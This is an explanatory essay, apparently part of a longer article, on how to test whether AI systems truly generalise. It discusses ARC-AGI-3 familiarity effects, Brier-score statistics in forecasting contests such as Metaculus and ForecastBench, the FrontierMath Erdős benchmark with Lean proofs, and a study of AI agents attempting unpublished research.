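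Live Science reports a different objection from independent researchers, who say Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. The foundation's description of the two harnesses doesn't support this for ARC-AGI-3, because the differences it mentions are in memory, not in advice about the games.

The two explanations are compatible. Practice on many imitation games could teach a model to work out hidden rules in general, just as Goddard and colleagues' small transformers handled new tasks once their training tasks were varied enough. People also bring practice to the test. Someone who has played video games for years expects keys to move things and the first level to be easy. Whether Astra's skill extends to open-ended situations depends on how much of it would remain if the format changed.

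### How to tell the difference

Familiarity can greatly improve a system's results. To measure this for images, Li and colleagues trained a network further on over 336,000 pictures with their six distortions. Its average accuracy on new pictures with those distortions rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted pictures stayed at about 99%. If the developers had kept this training secret, the improvement would have looked like a major advance in handling unfamiliar images.

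OpenAI could do the reverse experiment by training a copy of a model without any games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, then comparing it with the original. The comparison would be the most direct evidence, but it would be expensive, and outsiders would have to trust the company's filtering. A cheaper first step would be to disclose whether the training data contained such games.

Outsiders could change the format and retest people alongside the machine. They might use hexagonal cells, describe the scene in sound instead of colour, or let objects move while the player is thinking. Suppose the machine's score falls from 99% to 60% on the new games, while the average person's falls from 48% to 43%. The new games are then slightly harder, but most of the machine's drop probably comes from the unfamiliar format. If the two scores fall by similar amounts, the case that the machine generalises is much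 stronger.

The first few moves of each game can also provide evidence of prior knowledge. For each game, the foundation estimates the fewest moves needed by someone who already understands the rules, and compares this with people's best first attempts. The difference is roughly the number of moves people use to explore. If a machine regularly needs far fewer exploratory moves on the first level, before it has had a chance to learn anything, it probably already knew something about such games. The result would be clearer if the foundation also tested people with and without video game experience.

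A leak of the semi-private games would be easier to detect, because the foundation could compare a model's scores on those games with its scores on the fully private ones. The company would have to let the model run on a computer the foundation controls. The comparison would not reveal practice on imitations, which would help equally with both sets.

Even if all this evidence favoured generalisation, it would support only a limited claim. Astra must have completed every level to score 99.9%, because failing just the last level of one five-level game would have lowered its average over the 55 games to 99.4% or less. By the rule of three, 55 games without a failure show with 95% confidence that Astra would leave fewer than about 5% of further games unfinished. This bound applies only to games made by the same designers under the same constraints.

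ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Designers could make the games more open-ended by changing the rules halfway through or adding opponents that learn the player's habits, as the cyclic adversary did with KataGo. They would also need a new human baseline, because people who can work out fixed rules may do much worse against an opponent that has learned their habits.

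## Tests whose answers did not exist during training

The solution to a puzzle game can end up in a training set because the game's designers know it, so researchers also test systems on questions that nobody could answer when training ended. These include forecasts of future events, such as next September's oil price, and unsolved problems in mathematics. Other tests use research questions that a few people have worked on but not yet published.

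### Scoring a forecast

Metaculus is a website where people and AI systems forecast events, and it runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup. Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce* gives an example of a question: would a hantavirus outbreak affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius? Forecasters answer such a question with a probability p. A common way to score them is the Brier score:

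Brier score = (p − o)²

Here o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. Suppose Anna gives a 20% chance that the outbreak will spread and Ben gives 10%. If it stays small, Ben does better, scoring 0.01 to Anna's 0.04. If it spreads, Anna does better, scoring 0.64 to Ben's 0.81.

If the true probability was 20%, Anna's expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, and Ben's is 0.17. In general, an error in a forecast worsens the expected score by the square of the error, so forecasters can't expect to gain by stating a probability they don't believe. But Ben, the worse forecaster, still gets the better score on four out of five questions like this one.

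It therefore takes many questions to tell two forecasters apart. If d is the average difference between their scores and s is the standard deviation of the difference from question to question, the number of independent questions needed for a lead of two standard errors is

n = (2s/d)²

If two forecasters' average scores differ by d = 0.01, and the difference on each question has a standard deviation of s = 0.1, the expected lead reaches two standard errors at n = 400 questions. (In the example, d is 0.01 and s is 0.08.) An 80% chance of seeing a lead that large takes about 800 questions. After 50 questions, the worse forecaster is ahead about 24% of the time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) also cites 24% for a noisy forecaster against a perfect one over 50 questions.

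Real questions are often linked. For example, one war can decide questions about oil, inflation and airline shares. If questions come in groups of five, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, a test that would need 400 independent questions needs 400 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 1,200.

### The first AI win in a Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won a Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The contest had hundreds of entrants. The best systems come from start-ups and hobbyists, who combine large language models with software that gathers data and has several models debate the answer.

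The winner beat everyone who chose to enter, a less definite baseline than a selected panel. Finishing first among hundreds also usually takes some luck, and developers who enter many systems have many chances to get lucky. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written while the Cup was still running, described recent tournament successes as more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions. Its author works with Preseen, which builds such systems, and so has little reason to play down their results.

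Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's scale. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so a gap at least this large would occur about 93.5% of the time if the teams were equally good.

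| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so either team could really be ahead by as much as 6 points. The bots have clearly closed most of the 2025 gap, but the result doesn't show that the two teams are equal. The result also depends on which bots took part. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

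### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It uses two kinds of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events.

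Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported an earlier round in which the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081. Models had by then overtaken the general public's median forecast. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

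The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that they and the latest models had no questions in common, so the scores are adjusted for question difficulty. A score of 0.10, for example, counts as better on questions where most forecasters do badly than on easy ones. Without shared questions, the adjustment has to link the superforecasters to the newest models through other forecasters, and errors in those links affect the comparison.

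Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving machines are being compared with a fixed measurement of human performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but FRI also acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. People may have improved since 2024 too, partly because top forecasters now use AI.

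Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another concern, that if enough systems take part, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. If 20 systems each have an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. The real figure would be lower, because systems that answer the same questions tend to do well or badly together. Some evidence suggests that early leads don't last. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by April.

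FRI says its results are more consistent with parity than with outperformance. The Metaculus comparison supports this and is better evidence, because it doesn't rely on human forecasts from 2024. So the best systems are better than most people at these questions and about as good as the top human forecasters, but nobody has yet shown that they outperform those forecasters.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

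Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed hundreds of mathematical problems, and many remain unsolved. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI released a benchmark of 68 of them. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. A human solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

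A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture, that it assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms, and that every step is valid. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. One of the two, problem 126, is about adding numbers in pairs. The numbers 1, 3 and 5 give the sums 4, 6 and 8, whose only prime factors are 2 and 3. Astra proved that for n different numbers, the smallest possible count of primes that divide the sums grows faster than log n. The proof cost $247 and took 16 hours.

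Astra did better in less systematic trials with more spending and more attempts, solving five of the problems at least once. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all attempts at over $220,000. One of the five was a conjecture Erdős made in 1931, which Astra disproved in two of four attempts.

The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the ordinary proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

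By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. This total is much more impressive than 2, but it isn't a success rate. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about such evidence: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Nobody can calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems a company tried, how much it spent and how much its mathematicians helped.

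### A correct proof is not a comparison with mathematicians

A Lean proof is about the strongest evidence possible that a single answer is correct. Readers have to trust the checker and the translation of the problem into Lean, but not the model that wrote the proof. However, the proof verifies only that answer and doesn't guarantee that the system will get the next problem right.

It also doesn't show that the system is better than mathematicians. The set contained only problems that people had failed to solve, so their score at the start was zero. Waymo's replay of fatal crashes had the same bias. If the set had instead contained only problems that mathematicians solved last year, they would have scored 100%, and a machine could only have tied or lost.

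First Proof, another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, comes close to this second design. It uses problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of them. This shows that machines can do some of what mathematicians do, but again it doesn't show whether they are better than mathematicians.

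A fair comparison would use problems chosen before anyone had solved them, and give people and machines comparable resources. Bloom's list meets the first condition from August 2026 onwards, but not the second, because nobody knows how many hours mathematicians spend on these problems, and Astra could work on all 68 while a mathematician might choose one.

Mathematicians also decide which problems are worth solving. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark doesn't measure this, and that in much of mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it.

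### Research with unpublished answers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a whole research project. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. The agents tried to answer the questions without seeing the papers, and the researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

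The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for the model, further credit for experiments and web access. They did nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of hours of computation on rented processors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' first ideas were good, and the original authors said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong after those ideas failed in small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried several ways to detect distribution shift, found that none worked and concluded that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Automatic reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their papers were too weak, but the agents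 mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had much the same result, although that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. This makes it less likely that the original software was to blame. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Astra or Claude Opus 5, so the study may already understate what agents can do.

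Two papers are also a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. The reviewers had spent months on their own answers and may have been unsympathetic to a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues admit these weaknesses and say that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They released their materials, except those for the paper that is still private, so that others can check the verdicts.

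Blind review would remove one bias but add a lot of noise. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

The study has no human baseline under the same conditions. The original authors had much longer than six days, and people given only six might do badly too. Researchers could create a baseline by giving several experienced people the same question, budget and deadline, then having the original authors review their papers and the agents' without knowing who wrote which.

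### Who or what decides that an answer is right

| Test | What decides | Main weakness of the verdict | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournaments | The event | A single outcome says little about a probability, so testers need hundreds of questions | Professionals in the same tournament (Metaculus) or superforecasters from 2024 (ForecastBench) |
| FrontierMath Erdős | A proof checker | It rejects correct arguments that the model can't write in Lean | None under the same conditions |
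| Research by Kirgis and colleagues | The authors of the unpublished papers | The reviewers may be biased, and different experts may disagree | None under the same conditions |

Later events and proof checkers can confirm that a machine is right even when every expert thinks it is wrong, but human reviewers can't do this reliably. If an agent produced research far beyond its reviewers' understanding, they might reject correct work or accept a mistake they couldn't spot. The two rejected papers didn't raise this problem because their faults were plain.

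The more objective ways of judging answers work only for precisely stated questions. Somebody has to turn a vague worry about the economy into a question about a particular number on a particular date, or a mathematical idea into a Lean statement. Much of the work in an open-ended situation is deciding what the question is, and of these tests, only the research projects leave a substantial part of that work to the machine.

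### New answers to familiar questions

A system cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist during training, but the question may still be well within the training distribution. Suppose a system has to forecast whether oil will cost more than $90 a barrel at the end of next month. People have asked almost the same question every month for decades, so the system can do well by learning how much oil prices usually move in a month.

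This objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on the claim. Resemblance to old questions doesn't undermine the claim that a system forecasts better than people on tournament questions, because later tournaments will contain similar ones. But if the claim is that the system copes better with unprecedented events, an overall average can again hide a weakness. If one question in ten is unfamiliar, a system whose Brier score is 0.01 better than people's on familiar questions and 0.03 worse on unfamiliar ones is still 0.006 better overall.

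Testers can separate the two by asking independent judges to rate how many precedents each question has. By the formula above, they need about 44 unfamiliar questions to detect a disadvantage of 0.03, which means a tournament of about 440 questions. The judges have to rate the questions before anyone knows the outcomes. If testers picked out the events that surprised everyone, a forecaster who always said 50% would score very well.

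Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill doesn't fully carry over to a new kind of question. A conditional forecast estimates how one event would change the chance of another, such as how an election result would affect the risk of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article thought the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

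In mathematics, an open problem can likewise be solved with a familiar method. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even famous problems may need only a small change to existing techniques, and that experts can take a long time to judge how new an idea is. Astra disproved one of the conjectures six times, using what appear to be three different arguments, so it was probably not just repeating one memorized trick. But all three arguments could be combinations of known ideas, as many good human proofs are.

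A research project that starts with an ordinary question can become unfamiliar as it goes along. After several failed experiments, an agent's situation depends on its own earlier choices, and probably no published paper describes what to do next. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did worst at this stage, but two projects are too few to show that unfamiliarity was the cause. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on an idea. They could learn more by giving the unfinished project, including its failed experiments, to human researchers and to a fresh agent, and comparing what each does next.
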